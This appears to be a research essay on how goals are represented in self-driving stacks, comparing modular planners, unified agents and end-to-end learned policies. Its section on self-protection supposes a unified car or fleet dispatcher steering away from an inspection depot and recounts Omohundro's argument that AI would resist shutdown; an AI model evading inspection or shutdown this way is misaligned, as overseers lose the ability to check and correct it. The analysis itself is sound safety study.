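The table assumes that the engineers are outside the system. The last row has the papers' own verdicts.

| | Intentional stance | Agents and Devices | Discovering Agents | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Goal: the cheapest route to the destination | Agent | Agent for changes that reach the map | Maximum for total route cost |
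| Motion optimiser | Goal: low cost over the next few seconds | Agent if its cost is among the possible goals | Agent for changes that reach its model | High for its own cost |
| Feedback controller | Borderline | Device | Not an agent | Maximum for one simple penalty |
| Whole car | Goal: the destination, with exceptions | Agent over a whole trip | Depends on the variables and the change | High if the utility includes the request |
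| Thermostat | Borderline | Borderline | Not an agent without its designers | Not discussed |

The results differ most for the controller. It gets the maximum MEG score because MEG depends on how well a utility function predicts the controller's behaviour in normal conditions, but it fails the test in *Discovering Agents* because that test changes the conditions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a utility function may predict well in some conditions and badly in others, and suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues could help identify such cases.

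For the whole car, the result of a test depends largely on the period and the variables an observer chooses. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. A car's speed is also relative to a frame, and a speed camera can still measure it. Similarly, two experimenters should get the same result if they agree on the decisions, the utility and the changes to try.

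Observers who can't inspect the software have a harder task because they must infer the goal from behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists strong assumptions under which behaviour alone is enough to identify a goal. The observer must be able to see everything relevant and design new environments, and the system must maximise its utility perfectly in all of them. A modular stack doesn't meet the last condition for the trip as a whole, but its engineers can read the cost functions directly.

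The route planner does well on all four tests, but in each case the action is producing a list of lanes.

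## How the stack differs from a unified agent

A unified agent would use one world model, one utility function and one decision rule for every choice the car makes, from which road to take to when to brake and how far to turn the wheel. The comparison is useful even if no production car works this way, because it shows which features of a modular stack come from its division into layers and which a unified agent would also have.

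### One objective for the whole trip

For the trip to the station, a unified agent would look for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ], with a_t = π(b_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, including the car, the other road users and the traffic lights. As in a POMDP, the agent can't observe all of this, so it acts on a belief state, b_t, which is the probability it assigns to each possible state. An action, a_t, might be a small change in steering or braking. r is the reward at each step, T is the step at which the trip ends, and E is the average over all the ways the trip could go.

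Engineers could give a unified agent a reward of 500 units for reaching the station, minus 0.2 units per second of driving, with further penalties for discomfort and crashes. On an empty road, route A would earn 500 − 120 = 380 units and route B would earn 500 − 132 = 368. With the lorry in the exit lane, the agent would use the same units to compare the rest of the trip after a tight lane change with the rest of the trip after missing the exit.

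Nobody can solve the formula exactly for a real city. If the agent chose from ten actions every 0.75 seconds, as in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulations, a ten-minute trip would take 800 decisions and allow 10⁸⁰⁰ sequences of actions. Dynamic programming avoids listing the sequences by storing one value for each state. But if each of 20 nearby vehicles can have 1,000 combinations of position and speed, there are 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ states. The agent also has to choose actions for belief states, which are probability distributions over those states, and there are infinitely many of them.

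Numbers like these don't rule out good approximations. Sifakis (2018) presents a general design for such systems in *Autonomous Systems*, and explains that designers can compute a complete controller in advance only when the model of the environment is simple enough. In complex environments, the system plans over a limited horizon as it runs, and saves time by using heuristics and ready-made plan fragments. Dividing the task between a route planner and a motion optimiser is one such approximation. It reduces computing time and also lets separate teams build and test the parts.

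### Five points of comparison

| | Unified agent | Typical modular stack |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs | One reward sets the exchange rate for every decision | Each layer has its own weights and constraints |
| How far ahead consequences count | To the end of the trip | To the destination for road costs, a few seconds for traffic and comfort |
| After arrival | Depends on the reward | No destination until the next request |
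| New destination or shutdown | Depends on the reward and the model | A new request replaces the destination, and no documented cost covers shutdown |
| Replacing a part | Can change every decision | Mostly changes one layer |

An agent with a single exchange rate between comfort and time won't change lanes when the time saved is worth less than the comfort lost. It can still drive badly if the rate is badly chosen, because it would apply the same mistake everywhere.

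The longer horizon matters most when the drawback of a choice appears later. Suppose an electric car has 60 kilometres to go. It has enough charge to get there at 90 km/h, but at 110 km/h it would have to stop for ten minutes to recharge. The trip takes 40 minutes at the lower speed and about 43 at the higher one, so a unified agent that models the battery would drive at 90 from the start. A motion optimiser with a reference speed of 110 km/h would penalise driving at 90. The route planner might add a charging stop, but the car would drive at the lower speed only if engineers gave some component an energy model and a way to change the reference speed.

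Whether the goal outlasts the trip depends less on whether the system is unified than on how its designers define the task. If a unified agent's reward stops at the station, the agent has no preference about what happens afterwards. If engineers reward it for every passenger it delivers over the life of the car, it has a reason to look for the next passenger. Autoware waits for a request because its designers treat each trip as a separate task, and a unified agent could be designed the same way.

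How the agent responds to a change of destination also depends on how engineers write the reward. If the agent gets 500 units for reaching the station, a passenger who redirects the car to the hospital takes those units away, so the agent has a reason to ignore the request. Engineers could instead give the 500 units for reaching whatever place the passenger last requested. The new request is then just information about where the reward is, but the agent would earn more if it could get the passenger to choose somewhere closer.

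Sifakis separates the goals from the planning instead. In his design, a goal manager keeps the list of goals, gives critical ones priority over goals such as saving energy, and passes its selection to a planner. Another agent can ask the system to add or remove a goal. A driving stack treats the destination similarly, since the route planner searches for a route to whatever goal it receives. However, a typical stack has no goal manager for the whole car, and separate formulas handle the trade-offs below the route planner.

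Each design has an advantage in the last row of the table. If engineers give a unified agent a better model of tyre grip, it may choose a different road on icy mornings as well as brake earlier. Replacing the motion optimiser in a stack doesn't change the route, even when the new optimiser's output could show that the hill road is a bad choice. This separation lets engineers predict what a replacement will affect, though not perfectly, because a change to one layer can upset the tuning of the next, as Sadat and colleagues found.

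"Unified" here describes how a system makes its choices, so a unified agent's code can still have many modules. Layers that pass each other the exact remaining cost of the trip are together doing one calculation, so the table's two columns are the ends of a range.

### The argument for self-protection

A whole-trip objective can also give a system a reason to resist interference. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that nearly all sufficiently powerful AI systems would have such a reason, whatever their goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, uses the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. It would play no more games after a shutdown, so allowing one would serve its goal very badly. He predicted that the robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains that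 the more copies there are, the less it matters if one stops working.

The robot doesn't need a survival instinct for this. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to a single conditional about chess and shutdown.

The same reasoning applies to the goal itself. A future version of the system with a different goal would stop working towards the present one, so the system has a reason to keep its utility function as it is. Omohundro allows for three exceptions:

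- a utility function that refers to its own stored value
- a utility function so large that the system gains by deleting parts it doesn't expect to use
- an agent that adds a desire for revenge, and lets others know about it, to deter them from harming it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help with almost any final goal. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that the orthogonality thesis weakens the instrumental convergence thesis, because if intelligence can serve any goal, it can also serve goals that don't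 lead to self-protection.

A unified car can have an incentive to avoid inspections even if nobody gave it that aim. Suppose route A passes the company's depot, where staff stop one car in twenty for an inspection and cancel its trip. If a completed trip on route A yields 380 units and a cancelled trip yields nothing, the route averages 0.95 × 380 = 361 units. Route B avoids the depot and yields 368, so the agent takes route B.

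Omohundro (2008) describes such drives as tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. Engineers could counteract this one by crediting an inspected car with the 380 units it would have earned. Route A would then be worth 380 units whether or not staff stopped the car, so the agent would drive past the depot.

The incentive can also be reversed. If the reward only penalised time and gave nothing for arriving, an inspection near the start of the trip would spare the agent almost all of the penalty. Route A would then average about −114 units instead of −120, so the chance of an inspection would make it slightly more attractive.

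### Checking the premises against the stack

The argument needs four premises:

- The system chooses actions by predicting how well they serve a goal.
- Its model includes the possibility that someone will switch it off or change its goal, and the effect this would have.
- At least one of the actions it can choose makes this less likely.
- The loss counts in its score and outweighs the cost of preventing it.

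Karnofsky objected that Omohundro had built the first premise into his definition of AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. The premise is partly true of a driving stack. The route planner and the motion optimiser both choose among alternatives by predicted cost, but neither predicts how the whole trip will unfold in traffic.

The second premise fails for the documented designs. The costs in Lanelet2's routing modules and the formulas of Apollo's EM planner include no variable for whether the car will still be running in a minute and no term for keeping the present destination. In the depot example, the route planner would compare 120 with 132 and send every car past the depot. If the passenger switches to the hospital, the planner searches for a route there without comparing the two destinations.

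The third premise is true in a physical sense, because a car can drive away from a technician who wants to switch it off. The motion optimiser might seem to avoid her because its obstacle penalty favours keeping a distance from anyone on foot, and it would keep the same distance from a shopper on the same path. An agent protecting itself would treat the two differently if it could tell them apart.

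The fourth premise also fails for the motion optimiser. Its score covers only about the next eight seconds, so a shutdown one minute from now would not change that score.

Some features of Autoware look like goal protection, but a rule against leaving a moving car without a route explains its behaviour better than a rule protecting the original destination. While the car is driving itself, the software rejects requests to clear the route, and after an emergency route it tries to return to the original one. But it can accept a request for a different destination, which would remove the old goal just as clearing the route would.

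Every driving stack avoids collisions, which is also a form of self-protection. Omohundro argues that an agent protects itself because damage would interfere with its goal. In the EM planner, however, engineers wrote the obstacle penalty directly into the cost function, and the car would avoid a lorry just as carefully whatever its destination. Drexler allows for this case, as he holds that such goals can also arise as services that people intend a system to provide.

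### Short horizons and narrow models

Modularity isn't what keeps these cars from resisting shutdown. Imagine that a robotaxi company adds an automated dispatcher that assigns trips to maximise the number of passengers each car carries in a month. Its model predicts from past data that cars working near the depot are more likely to lose a day to an inspection, so the dispatcher could keep its busiest cars on the far side of the city. Those cars would be evading inspection, even though the system would still be modular. The route planner, behaviour layer and motion optimiser would drive the trips as usual, and none of them would represent the depot as something to avoid.

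A single objective does not by itself lead to self-protection. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, plans towards winning the whole game, but its model covers only the board. It can't compare a future in which someone unplugs the computer with one in which nobody does, so it has no basis for preferring either. A unified driving agent with an eight-second horizon and a model limited to roads and vehicles would have much the same limitation.

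A longer horizon alone also doesn't give a planner an incentive to avoid shutdown. Junior's estimate of the remaining travel cost extended to the next checkpoint, but it would have been the same if the team had planned to switch the car off at the next junction. The incentive requires both a model that includes shutdown and a score that covers enough of the future to include the resulting loss.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) says that a planner has strategic awareness if its model can represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Carlsmith thought that self-driving cars lack strategic awareness because they combine long-range route planning on a sparse model with short-term predictions of behaviour on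 the road. He said he hadn't investigated the matter, but the published designs of Apollo and Autoware fit his description.

Modularity explains why different layers can make inconsistent trade-offs, and why engineers can often replace one layer without changing the others. It also makes the premises easier to check, because an engineer can list a route planner's inputs in an afternoon and see that shutdown isn't among them. It would be harder to show that a component with a very broad model doesn't take shutdown into account, wherever it was in the stack.

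### Tools, services and agents made of parts

The debate that Karnofsky started already included the question of whether a collection of limited components can amount to an agent. In his account, tools and agents both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, and differ only in whether they display the result or carry it out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate these two steps in most or all modern software, so they can build the tool without the agent. He also expected a tool to have no reason to deceive its users, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world.

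This proposal suits some parts of a driving stack better than others. A route planner works well as a tool, as navigation apps show. Engineers could also display the motion optimiser's trajectory on the windscreen, but it produces a new one about ten times a second, too fast for a driver to read and respond to.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* bases an economic argument on this kind of delay. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the whole process. The better the software becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Customers add to the pressure, because they would rather be driven to their destination than receive excellent advice about the route. Branwen accepts that regulation and fears of rare disasters or fleet-wide hacking may slow or stop the change, but he expects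 the pressure to continue.

Robotaxis are good evidence that economic pressure favours software that acts, which is what Karnofsky meant by an agent, since passengers pay for the trip and not for directions. They are much weaker evidence that the market favours unified agents, because software that acts need not have one utility function. A modular stack can also take someone to the station, and the passenger has little reason to care how many cost functions it uses.

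Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations learns more efficiently. If so, developers may come to prefer systems that learn the whole task over systems engineers assemble from parts, even when customers can't tell the difference.

Drexler argues that highly capable AI could consist of many services that each perform a task, rather than one unified agent. The services can include agents, but in his view progress in AI doesn't depend on them. Each service may count as an agent on its own, yet a system of rational agents need not maximise any utility function. The driving stack is a small example. Finding a route, tracking a trajectory and parking are bounded tasks, and layers that each optimise their own task can still make choices that don't reflect a consistent trade-off between their goals.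 Drexler warns that AI services bring ample risks of their own, and says that the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging among them need further study.

The dispatcher that keeps cars away from the depot would be an example of such behaviour, and Carlsmith's definitions allow for it. He counts a system as an agentic planner if it uses a model of the world to choose plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. It doesn't have to maximise expected utility, and it may have no objectives between tasks. He also leaves open that such a system could consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans in this sense by itself. The test is whether people can predict the system's behaviour by treating it as a planner. As he understands it, various self-driving cars qualify.

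Drexler and Carlsmith can both be right about the same car, since it can plan and carry out a trip without maximising a single utility function. They disagree about how reassuring the division into parts is. Today's driving stacks can't settle this, because their models are too narrow to show what happens when specialised components with much broader knowledge work together.

### Recent descriptions of agents

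Research from 2025 and 2026 tends to describe agents more by what they can do and who directs them than by whether they have a single utility function. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* scores four systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. These include efficacy, which is the system's power to affect its environment, and generality, which is the range of tasks it can perform.

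| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car scores higher than AlphaGo on every dimension, although AlphaGo has the clearer single objective of maximising its chance of winning. The car scores 4 for goal complexity because it must balance and sequence many subgoals. To score 5, a system would need to generate its own goals without limit. Unity of purpose isn't one of the dimensions. That seems reasonable for a regulator, because a two-tonne car that drives itself through a city can do a great deal of harm whether or not its layers assign the same value to time.

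*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. An "entity" sets the goals and a "system" works to achieve them. In a robotaxi, the passenger would be an entity and the car part of her system. To stay in control, an entity must be able to change its goals. The system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with disturbances. The goals of its subsystems must also be sufficiently aligned with the higher-level goals and with each other.

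The last requirement is weaker than a shared utility function, and a modular stack can meet it. The motion optimiser's objective doesn't need to include reaching the station, as long as minimising its short-term costs along the requested path usually gets the passenger there. A car that makes a needlessly rough lane change is imperfectly aligned in this sense but can still get the passenger to the station.

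Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. During the San Francisco power cut, a passenger in a robotaxi stuck at a dark junction could still want to go to the station but no longer have a reliable way to get there. The car was waiting for an answer from a queue and had not taken control for any purpose of its own.

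## Where the goal goes in end-to-end learned driving

An end-to-end policy is a model that developers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a trajectory or control commands. It performs most of the functions of the behaviour layer and the motion optimiser, so the car may have no explicit lane request or hand-written cost function. Something must still make the car turn left at one junction and right at the next to get the passenger to the station.

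Engineers can usually look up how a policy receives the route, since it is one of the model's inputs. It is much harder to find out what goal the policy has learned. That goal may differ from following the route, because a policy can receive the right route and hardly use it.

### Commands, target points and routes

In imitation learning, developers train a network to reproduce recorded driving. A camera image of a junction isn't enough for this, because one driver turned left there and another went straight on from almost the same spot. In 2018, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues proposed conditional imitation learning, in which the network also receives a command such as "turn right at the next junction". Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) explain in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that such a command removes the ambiguity but contains no information about where the lanes are.

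Developers now use three main kinds of input:

- a command from a short fixed list, such as left, right or straight on
- a target point, which is a position further along the route, relative to the car
- a longer piece of the route, as a series of points or lanes, or as text

A route search usually produces all three, and they change as the car moves. A policy that receives only "turn right" has no record of the station, much like a motion optimiser that receives only a lane request.

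Commands can also hide the reason for a manoeuvre. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that datasets often derive the command from what the recorded driver did over a fixed time or distance. If a driver changes lane early for a distant turn, the label is "go forward", because the turn comes after that interval. In the lorry example, a car 300 metres from its exit should already be moving over, but training data labelled this way would pair the same command with some drivers changing lane and others staying put.

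Hua and colleagues gave their own model a short series of points along the route, plus instructions like those from a phone's navigation app, such as the next turn, the distance to it and what follows it. They tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from one recorded moment. The model scored 85.9 with no navigation input, 86.1 with a command, 87.7 with four points ten metres apart, and 88.2 with the points and the instructions.

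### Steering by the target point

Jaeger and colleagues compared commands with target points in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained two versions of TransFuser, a widely used end-to-end policy, and tested them on 16 routes in towns not in the training data. They trained each version three times and ran each network three times.

| Input | Share of route completed | Route deviations per km |
|---|---|---|
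| Command | 56% | 0.86 |
| Target point | 84% | 0.00 |

The target points were in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. To find out why they helped so much, the researchers forced the car out of its lane, a situation that the training data didn't cover. The planned path then headed for the nearest target point. If the point was close, this brought the car back to the middle of its lane. If it was beyond a bend, the path cut the corner into the opposing lane.

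The recorded driver always passed through the target points, so "steer toward the point" and "follow the road along the route" fitted the training data about equally well. Jaeger and colleagues call the first a shortcut. In one scene, the network's path cut a corner even though the network also produced a fairly accurate map of the road, so it had information about the bend that its path did not reflect.

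The researchers suspected that averaging the network's image features before planning discarded information about where things were. A design that kept this information raised route completion to 93 per cent and halved collisions with static objects. Adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras cut these collisions by a further factor of five.

A test can also do some of the route following for the policy. Bench2Drive, a popular benchmark built on CARLA, has a default controller that turns the policy's planned path into steering. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that this controller often replaced the policy's steering with an angle towards the route's target point. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. They switched this off and tested two well-known policies again on ten routes:

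| | Score with the default controller | Score with the policy's own steering |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 |

They also tested a program that ignored all sensor data, drove at 5 metres per second and steered for the target point. It scored 48.57. Ten routes are a small sample, but the drop for UniAD is very large. Much of UniAD's route-following in the original runs came from the benchmark's controller, although an observer would have thought that both policies were trying to follow the route.

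A policy can also come to rely on the route input without anyone intending it. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a policy extra training on examples in which they had pushed the car off its line at a junction. The policy learned to undo the push, partly by following its route input more closely. When they moved the route sideways by 1.75 metres, the planned path moved by 38 per cent of that distance, about twice as far as for a policy given the same amount of extra training without such examples.

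The extra training made the policy drive worse in a simulator whose routes are several metres off the lane at corners. The researchers picked 12 turns that the policy had driven cleanly before this training. Afterwards it drove only two of them cleanly, but it drove 11 cleanly when they supplied a route that matched the lane.

### What happens when the command changes

A direct way to test whether a policy uses its command is to change the command. Hua and colleagues did this with TransFuser on NAVSIM. It scored 84.0 with the correct command, 84.4 with none and 84.7 with random ones. On these figures alone, the command, and so the passenger's destination, appears to have little effect on TransFuser's driving.

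The command hardly affected the average score, but it changed some plans a great deal. At a roundabout where the recorded driver went left, the command "turn right" produced a path against the traffic.

*Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this. Each NAVSIM scene comes with only the command the driver carried out, and most drivers go straight. A policy can therefore score well by guessing the likely direction from the scene.

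Wu and colleagues took 14,918 junction scenes and added a command for every direction that the road allowed. For each command, they checked whether the planned path ended on the corresponding route. Paths from Hydra-MDP, a strong learned planner, did so for 69.6 per cent of the commands in the test scenes. Training on the extra commands raised this to 74.8 per cent. The same training raised the figure for the researchers' own planner, NaviHydra, from 73.9 to 87.6 per cent, but its average driving score on these scenes fell from 91.4 to 88.0. They attribute the fall to turning being harder than driving straight on.

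A planner that produces the same path under "left" and "right" is acting from habit, like the rat that keeps running to where the water used to be. By that standard, Hydra-MDP was goal-directed at some junctions but not at others.

Navigation input matters more in closed-loop tests, where the policy's own actions determine what its cameras show next. *LaWanle* is a closed-loop benchmark of 269 turns in three simulators, which reproduce real streets from driving recordings. One policy it tests, garage, receives target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. Its developers also released a version trained without them. That version's pass rate was 7, 19 and 29 percentage points lower in the three simulators, mostly because it chose the wrong way. In the simulator with the largest drop, it went straight on or turned the wrong way in 39 per cent of runs. The version without target points comes from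 an earlier stage of training, so the missing route may not account for the whole difference.

### Which systems keep a route planner

Autoware keeps its route planner when developers switch to the learned Diffusion Planner. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* sets out further steps towards learned driving. One of them combines perception and planning in a single network, which still takes a map as an input.

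The Diffusion Planner starts with a rough or random trajectory and refines it repeatedly until it looks like the driving in its training data. *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (Yun, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) lists the planner's inputs, which include the lanes, the traffic lights, the movements of other vehicles, the route and a goal pose. This learned planner therefore receives more information about the destination than Autoware's rule-based motion layer needs. Autoware's version history lists "route termination learning" among the changes of September 2025, so the developers apparently had to train the planner to end a trip properly.

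NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 also needs other software to compute the route. Gao and colleagues list the model's navigation input as a text description of that route.

Tesla's arrangement is harder to establish. Dynamic routing around road closures appears in the release notes for version 13 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (Tessie, *Version 2025.14.9*, 2025). In the version 14 notes, which Electrek (2025) published in October 2025, Tesla said it had added "navigation and routing into the vision-based neural network" to handle blocked roads and detours in real time. The notes for version 14.1.4 contain the same line (Tessie, *Version 2026.4.5*, 2026).

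This could mean that the network now searches for a route by itself, or that a separate planner still supplies the route and the network can either depart from it when the cameras show a barrier or prompt the planner to search again. The notes are compatible with all three possibilities. In each case, the destination still has to come from outside. In version 14, the driver can specify it in more detail by choosing between a car park, the street, a driveway, a garage and the kerb.

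### What training optimises

Imitation learning adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make a loss small. A typical loss is

L(θ) = average of |π(o, c) − τ| over all recorded scenes

Here o is the sensor data, c is the command, target point or route, π(o, c) is the trajectory the network produces, and τ is the trajectory the human driver took. Hua and colleagues trained their model with a loss of this form.

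The exit shows what c contributes. Suppose half of the recorded drivers take the exit, which puts them 3.5 metres to the right of the other half. If the network has no command and predicts a sideways position of x metres, its average error is

½|x − 3.5| + ½|x|

The loss equals 1.75 for every x from 0 to 3.5, so driving along the line between the lanes gives the same loss as choosing either lane. If the loss squared the errors, driving on the line would give the lowest loss. Adding a command removes the problem because each group of drivers then has its own correct answer.

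Speed can be ambiguous in the same way even when the route is clear. The recorded driver in Jaeger and colleagues' experiments was a program that drove at only four speeds: 29, 18, 7 and 0 kilometres per hour. TransFuser's planned speeds covered the whole range in between. At a green light that might turn red, it planned to slow down, because its output was a compromise between driving on and stopping.

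A passenger would probably call this caution, although the loss contained no term for risk. The compromise was still useful. When the researchers made the network choose from the four speeds and always used the most likely one, collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. Averaging the four speeds, weighted by the network's confidence in each, reduced the rate to 0.83.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make an expected total reward large:

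J(θ) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. The policy drives in a simulator, and training makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward than expected. In *Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning* (Hu, 2025), an engineer at the robotaxi company Motional describes rewards for safety, comfort and obeying traffic rules. Tesla also uses reinforcement learning and reported an upgrade to that stage of training in June 2026, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026).

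The station appears in neither formula. It affects L only through c and through the recorded drivers, who all had destinations. It affects J only if the reward includes a term such as progress along the route; without one, the best policy may be to stay parked.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a real score with this flaw. Bench2Drive rated comfort second by second, so a car that stood still kept being rated comfortable. Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time spent stationary. The score was misleading even without a policy trained on it, and training on it alone would tend to produce a car that doesn't move.

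### Looking for an objective inside the network

The imitation loss L and the reward objective J are objectives of the training process, and the finished network need not contain either. The car can't minimise L on the road, because L compares each plan with a human trajectory, and no human is driving. The network could in principle calculate J internally, but training selects weights only for the behaviour they produce, so a set of reflexes that produced the same behaviour would receive the same reward.

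The training data may also fit several objectives. In Jaeger and colleagues' experiments, it fitted both "steer for the point" and "follow the road".

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined a trained model as having an objective of its own only if it searches through possible outputs or plans and compares them by a standard it represents internally. They warned that this standard could differ from the one used in training. By this definition, a network that maps an image straight to a trajectory has no objective of its own, however well it drives, unless it does something like a search internally.

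To provide evidence of an internal objective, researchers would therefore have to find a quantity inside the network that tracks how good a plan is, then show that changing it makes the network choose a different plan. The evidence would be stronger if the same quantity predicted the network's choices in unfamiliar places, such as a junction where the old way of reaching the goal no longer works.

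Work on driving models has begun to address the first part. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) describes "readers" that estimate the quality of a diffusion planner's trajectories. In closed-loop tests, using a reader raised one planner's success rate from 29.4 to 31.1 per cent. With Alpamayo 1.5, which produced eight candidate trajectories at a time, scores rose and the car left the road less often, but collisions increased slightly.

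The planner may not use a quantity that researchers can read. If anything, the gains suggest that the planners weren't already choosing the trajectories that the readers rated best.

Repeated refinement isn't good evidence of an internal objective either. The Diffusion Planner refines its trajectory over several steps, using a network trained to recover recorded trajectories from noisy copies, so the process moves towards what people did in similar scenes. This resembles a search, but it doesn't compare a left turn with a right turn by what each would achieve.

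Gao and colleagues' experiments provide some behavioural evidence. On turns that a policy normally passed, they rotated the car by four degrees as it entered the junction. Depending on the policy, this made it fail between about a fifth and a third of the turns. Moving the car sideways by five centimetres had almost no effect. On turns that a policy had failed, they rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, which was typically under two degrees. This rescued about half of the turns, while rotations of the same size in random directions rescued almost none.

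A driver who wanted to get round the corner would correct such a small error without thinking. The policies' failure to do so is evidence against the idea that they robustly pursue the goal of completing the turn. It isn't conclusive, because a system can have a goal but lack the skill to reach it, and the researchers didn't establish what in the networks made the correction too small.

Some learned planners have an explicit objective. Hydra-MDP and NaviHydra start with thousands of fixed candidate trajectories. A network predicts how each would score on collisions, staying on the road, comfort and other measures, and the planner chooses the trajectory with the highest weighted sum. NaviHydra adds a term for ending on the commanded route. The sum uses logarithms of the predicted probabilities, with a weight of 0.99 for keeping a safe time to collision and 0.25 for the route.

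Here is how those two terms could decide a choice at a junction:

| | Chance of a safe time to collision | Chance of ending on the route | Score without the route term | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right, as commanded | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Go straight on | 0.98 | 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.42 |

Without the route term, the planner would drive straight on because that is slightly safer, but the term makes it turn right. If traffic lowered the turn's chance of a safe time to collision to 0.6, the turn's score would fall to −0.53 and the planner would go straight on despite the route term. The route is therefore a penalty that the planner weighs against safety, and an engineer can read from the weights how much safety the planner will give up to follow the route. Only the predictions that go into the sum are hard to inspect.

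### Waymo's combination of learning and structure

Waymo trains its driving system as a whole but keeps parts of it open to inspection. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a large model called the Waymo Foundation Model. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do, produces detailed maps and generates trajectories for the car.

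The parts of Waymo's model communicate through embeddings, long lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. This lets training use an error in the final trajectory to adjust every part of the model. The model also produces structured outputs that engineers can read, such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. In a typical modular stack, the next component receives only outputs like these. Waymo's model has the embeddings as well, so its decoder can use details that engineers did not think to include in the structured outputs.

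The full model is too large to run in a car. Waymo adapts it into three large "teacher" models: the Driver, which produces trajectories, the Simulator, which creates situations to practise in, and the Critic, which evaluates the driving. It then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do.

The Driver learns by reinforcement learning in simulation, where the Critic helps to supply the rewards and penalties. The Critic also searches the fleet's driving on the road for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those moments, adds them to the training data and tests the result in simulation before releasing it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, the Critic assesses safety, compliance with traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortable its braking feels.

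This training therefore optimises partly for a learned judgement of good driving. That avoids some problems with hand-written rewards, but the Driver can only learn what the Critic detects. If the Critic failed to notice when cars wait too long at dark junctions, for instance, training would do little to correct this. Waymo says that a separate Critic keeps the Driver from "grading its own homework", though both models derive from the Foundation Model and could miss some of the same mistakes.

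The last component is an onboard validator, which checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls this layer independent, but also says that the Foundation Model's structured outputs make it possible to validate trajectories on the road. If the validator used only the Driver's list of objects, it would not check for a collision with a lorry missing from that list. Waymo doesn't explain in the two posts how much of the validator's information is separate.

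Neither post describes how the passenger's destination reaches the Driver, but Waymo gives one example of the Driver influencing the route. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, the vision-language model can prompt the car to take another route or turn round.

### The argument over pure end-to-end driving

Waymo uses "pure end-to-end" for a network that takes in raw sensor data and directly outputs steering commands. Its main objection is that people can't easily tell how such a network reaches a decision, so failures are hard to foresee or explain. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, adds that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car can't start over after a mistake. He says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found them "not able to meet our safety bar" at its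 scale.

Waymo is just as critical of its own early design, which had separate models for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights. It now calls that approach "modular spaghetti" and prefers a few large models. Both sides therefore accept that learning should replace most hand-written rules, but disagree about whether to keep readable intermediate outputs and a separate check.

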